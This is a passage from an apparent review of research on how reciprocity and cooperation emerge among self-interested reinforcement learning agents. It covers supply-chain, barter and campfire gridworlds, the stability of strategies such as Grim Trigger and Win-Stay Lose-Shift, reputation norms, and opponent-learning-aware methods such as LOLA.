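With self-repair, a broken center's chance of mending itself at each step is 1 divided by the average repair time. The researchers tried several repair times. Self-repair significantly lowered the reciprocity score S, and most of the remaining care went upstream. The group reward did not improve significantly.

Bakker and colleagues conclude that self-repair undermines the dynamics that lead to reciprocity, perhaps because it changes the agents' incentives. Agent 1 normally repairs center 2 because agent 2 has no reason to help while its own center is broken. If center 2 repairs itself, agent 2 regains its reason to help without agent 1 doing anything. Upstream repairs can still be worthwhile, since they save an agent from waiting for its supply to resume.

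Self-repair also makes a center's condition a less reliable sign of a partner's behavior, because a center may work again without help. As a result, an agent that follows the own-center rule will also help neighbors that never help it.

An agent needs much less help when its center repairs itself quickly. At the stated entry rate, which averages one unit every ten steps, an agent at center 1 that never got help would process about 89 of every 100 arriving units if repairs took 10 steps, and about 31 if they took 100. Without self-repair, it would process four units before its center broke for good. With a repair time of 10, walking to another center may take as long as that center takes to repair itself, which would explain why the selfish agent in the substitution test had never learned to care.

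It is harder to explain why the group reward did not rise. The agents' own repairs may already keep the chain running about as well as self-repairing stations do. Results also varied a lot between runs, so eight runs may have been too few to detect a moderate gain. In either case, a manager who paid for self-repairing stations might get less cooperation and little extra output.

### Agents that always hold the same position do not learn to care

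Agents learned to care only when the center they held changed at random between episodes. Agents that always held the same center did not learn to care, even though learning should be easier for an agent that has only one job and gets all its experience in it.

Bakker and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning the agents adapted too narrowly to one situation. Each agent settled for the reward it could earn at its own center, because an agent gains little from repairing another center unless some other agent is likely to repair its own. The researchers believe experience in different roles helps agents overcome this, although learning takes longer.

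This explains the lack of reciprocal care better than the lack of upstream care, which agent 2 could discover without any change in agent 1's behavior. Agents may carry skills from one center to another. An agent at center 4 loses little by wandering off, so it can learn what a repair does while it is there. The same network can then use that skill at center 1, where an agent has no upstream center to practice on. The order in which agents learned upstream repairs in the second published run fits this explanation.

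The published comparison also shows only group reward, which is an insensitive measure of upstream care. Suppose every agent repaired upstream centers while its own center worked, but never repaired downstream ones. By the same reasoning as for the two-agent chain, agents 1 to 4 would process about 13, 10, 7 and 4 units, for a total of 34, compared with fewer than ten without repairs and about 200 or more in the branching networks described below. On a graph scaled to show the benefits of reciprocal care, a group with some upstream care could look much like a group with none. Care matrices for the agents with fixed positions would show whether those agents helped at all.

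Bakker and colleagues compare random placement to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. An agent that changes positions needs a policy that works at every center, but the agent can see where it is when it acts, so the same policy can produce different behavior at each one. Random placement may therefore help agents learn about other positions without giving them any reason to be impartial.

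### Distance raises reciprocity but lowers reward

To study distance, the researchers straightened the circular path into a line and varied the gap between neighboring centers from 2 to 20 tiles. Wider gaps lowered the group reward and raised S, but had no significant effect on the direction score D.

Agents earn less reward when centers are farther apart because they spend more time walking. They also lose much more by leaving a working center. With a gap of 2 tiles, a trip to the next center and back takes about 4 steps, and the agent loses an average of about 0.06 units at the stated entry rate. With a gap of 20 tiles, the trip takes about 40 steps and the agent loses 3 units. The loss rises about fiftyfold for a tenfold increase in distance because one unit can remain until the owner returns, but later arrivals disappear.

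According to Bakker and colleagues, reciprocity matters more when agents lose more by helping. An agent that gives up three units to help a neighbor needs a larger return than one that gives up almost nothing. But this loss mainly affects downstream help, because an agent whose supply has stopped loses little by going upstream, however far it has to walk. Larger losses could therefore just as well have discouraged downstream help and lowered S.

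Distance might instead raise S by discouraging help between agents that are far apart. With gaps of 20 tiles, agent 4 has to walk 60 tiles to reach center 1, and agent 1 has little reason to help in return. If agent 4 stopped making these trips, S would rise even if no pair of neighbors helped each other more. D should then fall, because less care would go upstream, but with only eight runs a small fall might not be statistically significant. Care matrices for each distance could distinguish this explanation from a real increase in mutual help.

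Distance may also change what the agents can see. If each pixel of their 13-by-13 image shows one tile, an agent at its own center cannot see a neighbor's center 20 tiles away. It would have to infer a breakdown from units no longer arriving, which works only if the neighbor is upstream. The experiment may therefore have changed both how hard it was to help and how easily an agent could tell that help was needed.

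Bakker and colleagues see a trade-off here between encouraging care and increasing group reward, and warn against pursuing reward at the expense of cooperation. But the higher S is a weak argument for moving centers apart, because S doesn't depend on how much care there is, and the agents at the more distant centers earned less as a group.

### Branching paths change which agents help each other

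All the experiments so far used a single chain. The researchers also tested three branching networks, each with four agents:

- **Early split:** after center 1, half of the units go to center 2 and leave, while the other half go to center 3 and then center 4.
- **Late split:** units pass centers 1 and 2, then go to either center 3 or center 4 and leave.
- **Split and rejoin:** after center 1, units go to either center 2 or center 3, and both branches lead to center 4.

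The table gives each agent's average reward per episode (the number of units it processed) and the efficiency (the share of entering units that reached a sink).

| Network | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Group reward | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early split | 126 | 4.0 | 56 | 48.5 | 234 | 26.1% |
| Late split | 136 | 117 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 269 | 8.5% |
| Split and rejoin | 119 | 31 | 31 | 17 | 198 | 8.4% |

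Agent 1 earned the most in every network because all the other agents need center 1. In the early split, agents 3 and 4 helped each other for the same reasons as on a single chain. No other agent has much reason to repair center 2. Agent 2 averaged 4.0 units, exactly the amount expected if its center broke once and stayed broken.

In the late split, agents 1 and 2 helped each other. Agents 3 and 4 are on separate branches, so neither depends on the other, and they did not form a reciprocal pair. Their averages of 9.5 ± 4.8 and 7.5 ± 6.2 units suggest that they got help in at least some runs, but the uncertainty is large.

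The network that splits and rejoins had several stable outcomes. In seven of the eight runs, agent 1 paired with at most one of agents 2 and 3, and in the other run it paired with both. Agents 2 and 3 each averaged 31 units, but perhaps hardly any run came close to that average. About 60 units would go down each branch, so if agent 1 paired with only one of the two agents, that agent could earn up to 60 while the other earned about 4. If each were the partner half the time, both would average about 32.

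These results suggest that a downstream agent is most likely to receive care if an upstream agent would otherwise lose a helper it cannot easily replace. Dependence alone does not seem to be enough. In the early split, agents 2, 3, and 4 all depend on center 1, but agent 1 can do without agent 2 because it can get help from agent 3 or 4. Agent 3 cannot replace agent 4, because no other agent gets units through center 3.

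### Why the highest reward does not mean the most deliveries

The late split had the highest group reward but few deliveries, because agents earn reward even for units that later disappear. Agents 1 and 2 earned 94 percent of the group's reward. Agent 2 processed 117 units, but only about 17 of them left the network. In the early split, agents 3 and 4 kept a whole branch open to the sink, so about 52 units got through.

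The networks also differ in how much reward is available. If no unit disappeared, each would bring an average of 2.5 points in the early split, where half of the units pass only two centers, and 3 points in the other two networks. With 200 entering units, the maximum group reward is therefore 500 in the early split and 600 in the others. The agents earned about 47 percent of the maximum in the early split, 45 percent in the late split and 33 percent in the network that splits and rejoins. Part of the late split's higher reward comes from having more centers on its routes, not from better cooperation.

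The figure of 200 entering units comes from dividing the number of units that left each network by its efficiency:

| Network | Units that left | Efficiency | Implied number that entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early split | 4.0 + 48.5 = 52.5 | 26.1% | 201 |
| Late split | 9.5 + 7.5 = 17 | 8.5% | 200 |
| Split and rejoin | 17 | 8.4% | 202 |

That is twice as many as the stated 10 percent entry rate gives on average over 1,000 steps. Chance can't explain the gap, because arrivals in a single episode would typically vary by only about 10.

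The paper does not explain the mismatch. Bakker and colleagues also give the 10 percent rate on their poster, beside the results for two of these networks, so it is probably not a misprint in one document. A higher rate, longer episodes or a second source tile would each give the right total. Comparisons between the networks still hold if all three used the same settings.

### Networks that determine who can meet

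The supply chain network determines which agents need each other's centers, but any agent can walk to any center. In most research on cooperation in networks, the links determine who interacts with whom. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) studied a network of this kind with 32 independent learners. Each agent played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against randomly chosen neighbors and could see only the opponent's previous action.

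Cooperation was more common in sparse networks and in those with longer paths between agents. These two features usually go together, but rewiring links can shorten paths without changing the average number of neighbors. In one set of networks, every agent started with four neighbors, and some links were then randomly rewired. Mutual defection stayed below 60 percent of interactions when the average path was longer than 3.5 links, but exceeded 90 percent in some networks with average paths shorter than 3. Rewiring also breaks up groups of agents that share neighbors, so path length may not be the only cause.

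*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a related result by Wang and colleagues. They found that spatial reciprocity, in which cooperation survives because agents interact locally, emerged only when agents both interacted and learned within overlapping neighborhoods.

In another experiment, Son and colleagues let agents choose their partners from the whole population. When agents saw only a partner's last action, also showing them the partner's identity reduced mutual cooperation to less than 30 percent of interactions. With five or ten past actions, cooperation stayed above 50 percent even when agents could see identities. Recognizing individuals makes direct reciprocity possible, but the researchers explain that it also helps defectors find agents that always cooperate and avoid those that retaliate.

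### A fair division of costs would not include downstream care

Bakker and colleagues contrast their results with the Shapley solution, a standard way to divide a shared cost. Each member of a group pays the average cost it would add by joining, taken over every order in which the members could join. Economists have used this method to divide the cost of maintaining irrigation channels among the farmers who use them.

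Suppose that each of the four centers on a straight chain costs 1 to maintain. Agent 1 needs only center 1, while agent 4 needs all four. If agent 1 joins first, it adds the cost of center 1. If it joins later, that center is already there and it adds nothing. Agent 1 comes first in a quarter of all possible orders, so it owes 0.25. In general, the agents that need a center split its cost equally:

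| | Center 1 | Center 2 | Center 3 | Center 4 | Total owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Agent 2** | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| **Agent 3** | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.08 |
| **Agent 4** | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.08 |

No agent pays for a center downstream of its own. If the agents divided repairs this way, all care would go upstream, so D would be 1 and S would be 0. But in the first published run, agent 1 repaired center 2 and agent 3 repaired center 4.

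The Shapley solution assumes that the agents can transfer value to one another, for instance by paying money, which Bakker and colleagues consider too simple for their world. Agents on the supply chain cannot pay each other, so agent 1 can reward agent 2 for its work at center 1 only by working at center 2. This downstream care can be seen as payment in kind. The agents' behavior shows that self-interested agents without money can divide the work differently from the Shapley solution. It does not show that the solution's standard of fairness is wrong, because the solution describes what each agent would owe under that standard.

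### Barter depends on having something to trade

Two older studies of other gridworlds also found that small changes in the environment can determine whether agents learn to exchange anything. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) trained 16 independent learners in Fruit Market. Each episode had five apple farmers and five banana farmers. An apple farmer harvests apples easily but has only a 5 percent chance per step of harvesting bananas. It earns a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. Banana farmers have the opposite abilities and rewards, so both sides gain from trade.

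Agents in Fruit Market make offers such as one apple for two bananas. If two nearby agents make compatible offers, the environment swaps the goods at once, so neither agent can take the other's fruit without giving its own in return. Trade emerged reliably under these rules, though it took longer when agents had to stand next to each other.

Trade almost never occurred when Johanson and colleagues removed a penalty for going hungry. Under this penalty, an agent loses 1 point per step once it has gone 30 steps without eating. Trained agents almost never incur it, but early in training it gives them a reason to carry spare fruit. Without it, agents ate their fruit immediately and mostly harvested the kind they preferred, so they had little to offer. When the researchers also made it impossible for agents to harvest the kind they preferred, trade returned, though more slowly than with the penalty.

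Raising the penalty for each move from 0.25 to 1 also largely eliminated trade. Trade reappeared when the researchers added a marketplace in the middle of the map that always offered the same swap. This suggests that trade was still worthwhile at the higher penalty, but that agents struggled to discover it together.

The learning algorithm mattered too. None of the 16 agents trained with A2C, an older actor-critic method, learned to trade in the same world, and half never did better than an agent that stands still and starves. The right incentives are therefore not always enough for exchange to develop.

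Johanson and colleagues also replaced the offers with simpler actions that let an agent drop fruit or give it to a neighbor. These actions are closer to care on the supply chain because the agent has to give something up before it gets anything back. Agents briefly tried both actions and then stopped using them.

### Exchange around a campfire

In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) found conditions under which agents learned to exchange food by dropping it and picking it up. Four agents gather fruits on one side of a map and greens on the other. An agent earns 1 point per step while it eats both kinds of food, but only 0.1 while it eats one kind. At night, agents lose up to 10 points per step unless they stay near a campfire in the center.

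For about 45,000 rounds of training, the agents gathered food by day and waited at the fire without trading. Then they began to exchange small amounts. In four of the five runs, they eventually formed two pairs that traded regularly. Each partner dropped half a unit of food, and the two then switched places to pick up each other's food.

The researchers tested whether these exchanges were conditional by taking control of one agent and making it cheat. In some tests it took back its own food after its partner had made an offer, and in others it tried to take the partner's food without offering any. Every partner they tested protected its food or took it back. The agents were less careful with outsiders, and the researchers stole food from seven of the eight pairs. In the fifth run, one agent regularly left food for a second agent that would otherwise have disrupted the first agent's trade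 with a third.

Agents traded less when the penalty for being in the dark was smaller. With a maximum penalty of 3 instead of 10, they stayed out longer to gather both kinds of food themselves. With no penalty, they sometimes dropped food they didn't need but rarely got anything in return. Self-repair on the supply chain may have a similar effect, since agents that can meet their needs alone have less reason to maintain a relationship with a partner. In Fruit Market, trade likewise returned when farmers could no longer harvest both fruits.

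Garbus and Pollack emphasize that the campfire also gives agents long periods with little else to do, so they lose little by trying something new. Downstream agents in the supply chain have similar opportunities when center 1 breaks and they have no new units to process.

Changing positions may help agents discover repairs on the supply chain, but it is not a general requirement for reciprocity. Bakker and colleagues write in their conference abstract that they do not expect their conclusions to apply generally. In the campfire experiment, the same four agents met in every episode and always started in the same corners, yet they learned to trade. Garbus and Pollack even suggest that repeated meetings with the same partner may be necessary for this kind of exchange. When they kept an agent's usual partner away from the fire, trade with other agents ranged from none to nearly the normal amount.

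More recent studies of exchange often use agents based on language models, which can trade from the start. *Internal vs. External* (2026) tells its agents how to propose, accept and reject trades, and that they can get what they need only by trading. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) also gives its agents ready-made moves for proposing and accepting trades. The agents in *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025) can break a promise, because they first agree on a trade and then decide how much to hand over. But the study instructs them to prioritize partners that keep promises, so they did not have to discover that preference through reward.

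## When reciprocity is stable for self-interested learners

Trained agents may still help each other only because they haven't yet learned that they would earn more reward by stopping. Geng and colleagues work out when helping is the better choice in games small enough to solve exactly. The answer depends mainly on the benefit b of being helped, the cost c of helping, and the discount factor γ.

### What makes a set of rules stable

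Suppose every agent follows a rule that prescribes one action for each observation. An agent could deviate from its rule once and then go back to it, while the others keep to theirs. The set of rules is stable if every such deviation, by any agent and for any observation, brings a strictly lower return than the prescribed action.

Geng and colleagues prove this for Q-learning and for actor-critic learning, which includes the supply chain algorithm. Small errors in a Q-learner's estimates don't change which action looks best, so no agent changes its behavior. Each agent then faces a fixed environment, and its estimates return to their correct values. Learning cannot settle on a set of rules that prescribes an action bringing less reward than some alternative. The proof assumes low learning rates and a separate table entry for each observation and action, so it does not cover neural networks,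 where one update can shift many estimates at once.

The condition must hold even for observations that would rarely occur if all agents followed their rules, because an agent that explores will sometimes encounter and learn from them.

### Three stable rules, and why tit-for-tat is not among them

Geng and colleagues analyze a repeated donation game in which each agent sees only what the two did in the previous round. When exploration is rare, three rules can be stable if both agents follow the same one: Always Defect, Grim Trigger, and Win-Stay Lose-Shift.

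| Rule | After both helped | After only one helped | After neither helped | Stable if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Defect** | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Always |
| **Grim Trigger** | Help | Refuse | Refuse | γ > c/b |
| **Win-Stay Lose-Shift** | Help | Refuse | Help | γ > c/(b − c) |
| **Tit-for-tat** | Help | Copy the partner | Refuse | Never |
| **Always Cooperate** | Help | Help | Help | Never |

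Under Grim Trigger, an agent that keeps helping earns b − c in every round, for a return of (b − c)/(1 − γ). If it refuses once, it earns b in that round and nothing afterwards, because both agents then refuse forever. Helping is better if (b − c)/(1 − γ) > b, which simplifies to γ > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the discount factor has to be above 1/3.

Win-Stay Lose-Shift punishes a refusal for only one round. An agent that refuses earns b, then 0 while both refuse, and then b − c as both resume helping. An agent that keeps helping earns b − c in each of the first two rounds, so helping is better if (b − c)(1 + γ) > b, or γ > c/(b − c). With the same numbers, the threshold is 1/2. It is higher than for Grim Trigger because a milder punishment deters only agents that give the future more weight. If b is less than twice c, no discount factor is high enough to make helping better.

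Tit-for-tat fails for a different reason. Against a partner that copies the last move, helping lowers the agent's reward by 1 now and raises it by 3 in the next round, whatever happened before. If the discount factor γ is above 1/3, the agent does best by always helping, even right after its partner has refused. If γ is below 1/3, it does best by never helping. Tit-for-tat requires helping after some outcomes and refusing after others, and no discount factor makes both worthwhile. Once an agent has learned to help unconditionally, its partner gains by always refusing.

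This is consistent with the good results for tit-for-tat in research on evolution, which usually compares whole strategies. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, for example, starts from games that continue with a fixed probability after each round, which affects the total payoff as a discount factor does. If every player uses tit-for-tat, a newcomer that always defects does worse than the rest when γ > c/b. But players using tit-for-tat never refuse each other unless one makes a mistake, so their payoffs don't show whether answering a refusal with a refusal is worthwhile. A learner that explores finds this out and learns to forgive.

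Geng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which agents learned to choose among 100 strategies instead of single actions. The population mostly defected at first, then moved through tit-for-tat to a generous version that helped about a quarter of the time after a refusal. It then kept cycling between generous tit-for-tat, unconditional helping, and a strategy that does the opposite of the partner's last move. Cooperation stayed close to 100 percent throughout the cycle, although no strategy was stable.

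### Exploration undermines Grim Trigger

Grim Trigger is stable only if an agent does best by refusing to help once cooperation has broken down. But exploration can make it worthwhile to try helping again, because the partner may help by accident in the same round, after which both agents go back to helping.

Suppose both agents act at random 10 percent of the time, so each departs from its rule in one round out of twenty. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, an agent that tries to help after a breakdown gives up 1 point for a one-in-twenty chance of restoring cooperation. According to the equations that Geng and colleagues use, restored cooperation is worth about 29 points more than continued refusal, so the attempt returns about 1.4 points on average, more than the agent gave up. The agent therefore learns to help after a breakdown, and Grim Trigger is no longer its best rule.

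Reducing exploration doesn't necessarily make Grim Trigger stable. Accidental reconciliations become rarer, but the cooperation they restore lasts longer, and for a very patient agent these effects roughly cancel out. With the numbers above, Grim Trigger is unstable at exploration rates between about 2 and 31 percent.

Exploration also makes Grim Trigger a poor way to cooperate even where it is stable, because one accidental refusal ends cooperation until both agents help by chance in the same round. If two agents followed the rule except for the 10 percent of actions that are random, both would help in only about 2.5 percent of rounds. With Win-Stay Lose-Shift, both would help in about 82 percent of rounds, since the agents usually recover from an accident after one round of mutual refusal.

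In the simulations by Geng and colleagues, agents that started out defecting learned Win-Stay Lose-Shift. The simulations used a discount factor of 0.999, a benefit five times the cost, and an exploration rate that fell to 1 percent. With that benefit-to-cost ratio and exploration rate, Grim Trigger is stable only for discount factors below about 0.986, so the agents could not have settled on it.

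### When the environment keeps the record

Agents can also reciprocate without seeing what their partners did. Geng and colleagues study a donation game with two states, where help is worth b_A in the productive state A and a smaller amount, b_B, in the degraded state B. The next round takes place in state A if both agents help and in state B if either refuses. Each agent sees only the current state.

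One possible rule is to help in A and refuse in B. A single refusal then degrades the environment, and both agents refuse from then on. Refusing ends all future cooperation, as it does under Grim Trigger, so the rule is stable if γ > c/b_A. Like Grim Trigger, it is fragile under exploration, because one exploratory refusal is enough to end cooperation permanently.

Another possible rule is to help in both states. A refusal saves c now, but the next round takes place in state B, where the partner's help is worth b_A − b_B less. Helping is therefore better if γ > c/(b_A − b_B). The agents don't need to punish each other, because the environment becomes less productive after a refusal. In simulations with b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and c = 1, agents that started out defecting learned this rule.

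Geng and colleagues write that one can prove the correspondence with Grim Trigger, but they don't print a proof. The published conditions support the claim. If b_A equals b_B, the state has no effect on payoffs and only records whether both agents helped in the last round. The conditions for helping in A and refusing in B are then exactly those for Grim Trigger, at every exploration rate. Unconditional helping is impossible in this case because b_A − b_B is zero.

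### A broken center as a degraded state

The two-state game helps explain why upstream and downstream repairs on the supply chain need different incentives. For agent 2, a breakdown at center 1 is like a move to a much less productive state, so agent 2 gains from the repair whatever agent 1 does. Similarly, agents in the two-state game help unconditionally when state A is sufficiently better than state B.

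A breakdown at center 2 affects agent 1 only through agent 2's behavior, so for agent 1 it is more like a change of state in a game where b_A equals b_B. Agent 1's help can therefore be stable only if agent 2's help depends on the condition of center 2. The substitution test showed this kind of dependence in agent 4, though for a different pair of agents.

The comparison is weaker for how damage starts and ends. In the two-state game, only a refusal degrades the environment, whereas supply chain centers break by chance and a refusal just leaves them broken.

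Recovery is also much easier on the supply chain, where a later repair of center 2 is enough to restart the exchange. Under the rule that corresponds to Grim Trigger, both agents refuse in the degraded state, so they need two accidents at once to escape. Exploration should therefore do less damage on the supply chain than it does to Grim Trigger.

### An illustration with supply chain numbers

Treating agents 1 and 2 as players in a repeated donation game gives a rough idea of whether the supply chain agents were patient enough. This simplification is an illustration and does not come from either study.

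Here, a round is the time between two breakdowns of a center. A repaired center processes 1/0.25 = 4 units on average before it breaks again, so we set b = 4. At the stated inflow of one unit every ten steps, a round lasts about 40 steps. The discount factor of 0.99 applies to each step, so a reward one round later counts for 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, times as much as an immediate one.

The condition for Win-Stay Lose-Shift, γ > c/(b − c), is the same as c < γb/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.67 and b = 4, the helper must give up less than about 1.6 units each time it helps. For Grim Trigger without exploration, the limit is about 2.7 units.

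An agent that leaves a working center for ten steps loses about 0.35 units, well below either limit. Some of the assumptions matter a good deal, however:

| Assumptions | Highest cost at which Win-Stay Lose-Shift is stable | Longest absence from a working center |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.6 units | 25 steps |
| Each of the 4 units discounted from its own arrival | 1.1 units | 20 steps |
| Inflow of 20 percent per step instead of 10 | 1.8 units | 13 steps |
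| Discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 | 0.06 units | 4 steps |

The discount factor makes by far the largest difference. With a factor of 0.9, an agent would have reason to help only if the trip barely reduced its own reward. Bakker and colleagues report results for only one discount factor, so training supply chain agents with several would be useful.

The reduction also predicts that helping should break down at long distances, which doesn't fit the results very well. With 20 tiles between centers, an agent that leaves a working center to help a neighbor loses about 3 units, too much for either rule to sustain helping, yet the reciprocity score S rose with distance. The agents may mostly have helped when their own centers were idle.

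The reduction's most important omission is that agents give up more by helping at some times than at others. In the donation game, a helper gives up the same amount after every outcome, whereas supply chain agents lose little by helping once both centers are broken. Stable reciprocity on the supply chain therefore depends on whether an agent will leave a working center to help, and an agent that can wait for a better moment to help may never have to.

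The reduction also treats the agents as equals, although only agent 2 gains directly from repairing the other's center. It assumes they act at the same time and can see what the other just did. On the real supply chain, centers break at different times, agents see only part of the world, and either of two other agents might do the repair. The episode also ends after 1,000 steps, so an agent that makes a repair near the end gets little or nothing in return. The calculation shows that the stated discount factor is high enough for reciprocity to be plausible at short distances, but it doesn't show that the trained policies are stable.

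### Reciprocity on networks

Bakker and colleagues argue that reciprocity emerges because of how the supply chain's network organizes the agents' interactions. They call this "exactly in line" with earlier work on abstract networks and cite *Direct reciprocity on graphs*, a 2007 paper by Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak. Their finding agrees with that work at most in general direction, because a link in the supply chain means one agent depends on another for its supply, not just that the two interact.

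In evolving populations, a network can support cooperation even without reciprocity. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* describes an earlier result for networks where every individual has k neighbors. If neighbors compete to replace an individual that has died, cooperation prevails when the ratio of its benefit to its cost, b/c, is greater than k. If individuals imitate successful neighbors instead, b/c must be greater than k + 2. But if individuals reproduce in proportion to their success and their offspring then replace a neighbor, defection always prevails.

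Direct reciprocity can add to a network's effect on cooperation. In *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity*, Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues (2013) combined a spatial population with strategies based on the previous round. Cooperation increased in every type of two-player game they studied, and it dominated even in prisoner's dilemmas with a strong temptation to defect.

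These results don't carry over directly to independent learners, which do not copy their neighbors or leave offspring next to them. Geng and colleagues find that a network alone gives learners no reason to contribute in an ordinary public goods game. In this game, the contributions of k players are multiplied by a factor r smaller than k and shared equally, so each player gets back only r/k of what it contributes, wherever it sits in the network.

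Cooperation can be stable if defection also degrades the group's environment. In this version, the factor is r_A in a prosperous state and r_B in a degraded one. Each defector in a group of k adds 1/k to the probability of degradation, and recovery requires every member to contribute. Contributing in both states is then stable if k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B), where γ is the discount factor, provided that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. With r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, the limit is about 4.4, so groups of three or four can sustain full cooperation but groups of five cannot. Larger groups do worse because each member has less influence on the shared environment.

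The number of groups an agent belongs to does not appear in this condition, but agents in sparser networks still reached cooperation sooner. Geng and colleagues attribute this to noisier updates from fewer interactions. A sparse network can help learners find a cooperative rule without making cooperation more rewarding. The noisier updates may also partly explain why Son and colleagues found more cooperation in sparse networks.

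Having several partners can make reciprocity harder. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) considers players in several repeated games at once, where what happens in one game affects behavior in another. It concludes that players then need to be more forgiving. The own-center rule creates a similar problem on the supply chain, because agents 1 and 2 also lose agent 4's help if agent 3 leaves center 4 broken.

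### Reputation

In a large population, an agent may never meet the same partner twice. Helping can still benefit the agent if others hear about it and prefer to help those known to be helpful. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity.

Geng and colleagues first study a simple reputation system called image scoring, in which an agent becomes "good" by helping and "bad" by refusing. A partner sees this reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes it is good. Under the Discriminator rule, an agent helps good partners and refuses bad ones. An agent that refuses a good partner saves c, but with probability q the next partner sees its bad reputation and withholds b. Helping is therefore better if γqb > c. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, partners must see an agent's reputation more than about a third of the time.

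The agents in this analysis had to refuse bad partners and could choose only how to treat good ones. If they were free to choose in both cases, image scoring would have the same flaw as tit-for-tat, because it would give them no reward for punishing bad partners. Helping a bad partner also earns a good reputation, so whenever an agent benefits from helping good partners, it benefits just as much from helping bad ones.

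More elaborate norms solve this by letting an agent keep its good reputation when it refuses to help a partner with a bad one. Geng and colleagues tested eight such norms, known as the leading eight, and found that the cooperative strategy matching each norm is stable if γ > c/b and agents can always see each other's reputations. In simulations, agents that started out defecting learned each of the eight strategies.

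In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) compared norms in a population of 50 Q-learners, divided into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5. The recipient of help gained ten times what the helper lost. They ran 50 simulations of 250,000 interactions for each norm, with a 1 percent error rate in carrying out, judging and recalling actions. They also measured fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group.

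Under Stern Judging, agents gain a good reputation by helping good partners or refusing to help bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. This norm led to high cooperation and fairness. When agents applied Stern Judging within their own group and image scoring to the other group, some populations became both cooperative and fair, but often only the majority benefited from cooperation.

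The learning rule in this experiment made reciprocity easier to discover. When an agent received help, it credited the benefit to its own last action in the same kind of situation, so the algorithm itself linked giving help to getting help. The supply chain agents had to learn that link from delayed rewards. The experiment had no discount factor, so it does not test the condition γq > c/b. Its results show that the choice of norm can determine who benefits from cooperation, even when all agents learn the same way.

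### Whether learners reach a stable rule

With b = 3, c = 1, γ = 0.99 and rare exploration, Win-Stay Lose-Shift and Always Defect are both stable in the repeated donation game, so which rule two agents learn depends on their initial estimates, how they explore, and how noisy their updates are. In the simulations by Geng and colleagues, noise moved the agents away from defection, but they had to compare only two actions for each of four observations, a far simpler task than learning to repair a center.

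A high discount factor doesn't always help. In the memoryless prisoner's dilemma that Goll and colleagues studied, an agent's action can affect how its partner treats it in the next round only by changing what the partner learns. Raising the discount factor there made the agents' behavior oscillate without settling, rather than making cooperation stable. Giving more weight to the future supports reciprocity only if the partner's future help depends on what the agent does now.

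To test whether helping in the supply chain meets the stability criterion, researchers could freeze all the trained policies, stop agent 1 from repairing center 2 after one breakdown, and then let it return to its usual behavior. Over many repetitions, they would compare its average discounted reward with the average when it makes the repair from the same starting point. If skipping the repair lowers agent 1's reward, helping is in its own interest in that situation, but if skipping raises the reward, agent 1 is helping only because it has not yet learned to stop.

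## Agents that influence how their partners learn

An independent learner updates its policy without accounting for how its own behavior affects what its partner learns. If an agent always helps, for example, its partner learns that it can refuse to help without losing anything. A learning-aware agent accounts for this effect. It may punish a refusal even though this lowers its own reward at first, because the partner may then learn to help.

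### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced an early and influential method of this kind, known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers in two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the agents' expected returns. An independent learner, which the paper calls a naive learner, adjusts θ₁ in the direction that increases V₁ most while θ₂ stays fixed:

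change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁ is the rate of change with respect to θ₁, and δ is the learning rate. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase the return it will get after its partner's next update. It assumes that the partner is a naive learner with learning rate η, whose next step will be η∇₂V₂. This adds a second term to the update:

change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much the first agent gains when the partner's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the first agent can redirect the partner's learning by changing its own policy. Together, they favor policy changes that lead the partner to learn behavior that benefits the first agent. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) stresses that the first agent treats the partner's learning step as dependent on the first agent's own policy. An agent that only predicted the partner's next policy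 would prepare for it without trying to change it.

A small example, which does not come from the paper, shows how the added term can produce reciprocity. Suppose the partner moves first. The agent then helps with probability p if the partner helped, and with probability q if it refused. Helping costs 1 and gives the other 3, so the partner gains by helping only if p exceeds q by more than a third. If both agents start by helping half the time in every situation, and η is 0.1, the two terms push p and q as follows (leaving out the common factor δ):

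| | Naive term | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p (help after being helped)** | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| **q (help after a refusal)** | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.4 |

A naive learner lowers both p, its probability of helping after being helped, and q, its probability of helping after a refusal, because helping reduces its reward by 1 in either case. A LOLA agent raises p and lowers q. Once p exceeds q by more than a third, the partner starts learning to help.

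The added term does not make agents generous in general. It is zero in a one-shot donation game where both agents act at the same time, because the agent's choice does not affect whether the partner gains by helping.

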